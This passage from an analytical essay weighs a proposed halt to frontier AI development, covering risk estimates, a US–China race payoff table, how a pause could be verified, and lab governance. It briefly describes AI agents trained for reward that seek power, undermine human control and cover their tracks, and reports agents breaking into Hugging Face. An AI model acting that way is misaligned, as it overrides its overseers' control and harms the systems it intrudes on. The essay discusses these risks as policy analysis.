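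The comparison shows what a much more capable being could do to a less capable one, but not what it would want to do, since intelligence alone doesn't give a system the wish to dominate anyone. Chimpanzees also didn't design humans, choose their upbringing or test them before release, whereas developers do all of this with AI, however imperfectly.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, suggests in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that a motive could come from training AI agents to get as much reward as they can. He says this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents suggest the possibility is more than theoretical. He puts the chance of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stresses that these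 are subjective beliefs.

Ralston doesn't put a number on the risk, and his case would be stronger if he did. "We don't know for sure" would be a reasonable defence if the risk were one in a million, but a hopeless one at 4% a year, since nobody would board an aircraft with those odds. He also complains that it is impossible "to know for sure" how unaligned models will act, but nobody has that certainty about any new technology. His demand for clear evidence is easier to defend than a demand for certainty would be.

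### Lives saved and money lost

Ralston believes that advanced AI will save lives, but he thinks specialised models can do it without RSI or general superintelligence. His examples are self-driving cars and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

Six days after Ralston's post, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, work usually done by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature. General models are evidently becoming useful in the field from which Ralston took his best example, so halting general AI would deprive medicine of some benefits.

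But specialised models had helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the experiment didn't show that general models can replace them. The GPT-6 models also already exist, and Ralston wants people to use today's AI more widely, so he would give up only the gain from their successors. His distinction is weaker as a guide to safety, because a specialised biology model can help someone design a pathogen without having general intelligence.

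A rough calculation, which isn't Ralston's, shows how much those successors would have to offer. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a pause that delays it by five years would lose 30 million lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the pause is worth it if it lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.4 percentage points, even ignoring future generations. If it only postpones the same risk by five years, those lives are lost without making extinction less likely. So the pause has to produce better safety research or better rules.

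Ralston briefly concedes that there "may be short-term economic pain", but says businesses have barely begun to use the AI they have. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about productivity, but it doesn't adequately address investment losses. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's valuation was close to $1 trillion by June. That valuation presumably reflects models the company hasn't built yet, so its investors would lose heavily from a stop even if every customer kept using the current models.

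### China

Ralston rejects competition with China as a reason to race, though many people in the industry say that if American labs stop, Chinese labs will get there first. He writes that winning is worth little "if the finish line sits on the edge of a cliff." He agrees that China is "not far behind" and calls for a verifiable international agreement.

This reference's own example shows when he is right. Two countries can each race to superintelligence or stop. If one wins and keeps control of its AI, it gains 100 and its rival loses 20. If the winner loses control, both lose 1,000. If both stop, both get 0. When both race, each is equally likely to win, and the winner loses control with probability $p$. When only one races, it can take more care, so the probability falls to $p/2$. The table gives one country's average result.

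| $p$ | Both race | It races, rival stops | It stops, rival races | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +19 | +89 | −30 | 0 |
| 10% | −64 | +45 | −69 | 0 |
| 20% | −168 | −10 | −118 | 0 |

When $p$ is 2%, the race is worth running. At 10%, both countries would be better off if both stopped, but each does better by racing whatever its rival does, so neither will stop without an agreement it can trust. At 20%, each does better by stopping whatever its rival does. Both countries do better if both stop than if both race once $40(1-p) < 1000p$, which happens at about 4%, but a country should stop regardless of its rival only above about 18%.

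These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that a country racing alone is more careful than two racing each other. If it is just as likely to lose control, a country whose rival won't stop does better by racing at any risk short of certainty, because stopping gives up the prize without reducing the danger. Ralston's cliff is therefore a good argument for an agreement with China, but a much weaker one for stopping without an agreement.

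He adds that China has "at least as much reason" to want a pause. The example supports this if China is behind. A country with a one-in-three chance of winning prefers a mutual stop once the risk passes 2%, while the leader prefers it only above about 6%. The trailing country also has more to gain from cheating, since secret work during a pause could put it ahead.

### How would anyone check?

The largest gap in the post is that Ralston wants the agreement to be "verifiable" but doesn't say who would inspect what. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately control the pace of AI development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Anthropic had already pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

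Counting missiles is easier for inspectors than telling whether a data centre full of chips is serving customers or running experiments on the next model. Public releases wouldn't reveal this either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. Tadepalli favours restricting the computing power that labs use for research, which would at least give inspectors something physical to measure. Lucid Computing, the SAIF startup that verifies where AI models run, works on part of the problem.

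Critics think a pause would be unworkable or do more harm than the risks it is meant to reduce. At a conference in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. The brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). That seems exaggerated for now, because the largest training runs need huge data centres and inspectors could concentrate on those. The objection will become stronger as better algorithms let people train the same model on fewer chips. Although he later signed the statement against Anthropic, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that there was "Zero chance" of a slowdown, and that Elon Musk alone would prevent it.

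### Leave the lab, or work from within?

Ralston's appeal to individuals avoids the problem of verification, since researchers can resign without a treaty. But a lab can replace one researcher, and if only the most worried people leave, the less worried ones remain in charge. Coxon's resignation mattered mainly because of the publicity. His post drew more than 100 million views in a day, and dozens of politicians called for new rules, according to Thompson.

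A mass walkout would be different, but the opportunity may not last. As long as AI multiplies what each human researcher can do, losing one hurts the lab more than it used to. Once AI can do the research alone, a lab can carry on without human researchers. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted it might have AI capable of this within 18 months.

Christiano took the opposite course from Coxon, announcing in September 2026 that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. He shares much of Ralston's diagnosis. He believes that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and that losing control of superintelligence could kill most people. But he thinks developers can improve their safeguards, slow down where necessary, share evidence about risks and agree on common standards without waiting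 for a treaty.

The two positions are partly compatible, since Ralston asks people who make AI more capable to leave, and Christiano's job is to oversee those people. They disagree about whether a lab that keeps building AI can be part of the solution. The danger in Christiano's approach is that a respected critic on the board can make OpenAI look safer than it is. He anticipates this by saying that his joining is not an endorsement and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify. If OpenAI refuses to slow down when its committee sees good reason to, Ralston's advice will look better.

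### The case for resilience

The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject the choice between racing to superintelligence and defending the status quo. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published eight days before Ralston's post, they accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

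METR's findings are compatible with this view, because much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. A model that gets twice as good at those every few months may still be slow to master the judgement that research, business or politics requires. If so, there is more time than Ralston thinks. This view also helps his case, because if organisations are slow to absorb new AI, pausing its development costs the economy less.

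However, slow institutions don't protect anyone from a system that acts without them. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a diagnostic tool, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the company having to adopt anything. The argument about institutions is therefore stronger for AI's benefits, and for harms such as job losses, than for loss of control.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Ralston had spent much of 2026 working on one form of it, the Bio Action Plan, but *Stop!* doesn't mention biosecurity or any other defence that would work even if the labs ignored him.
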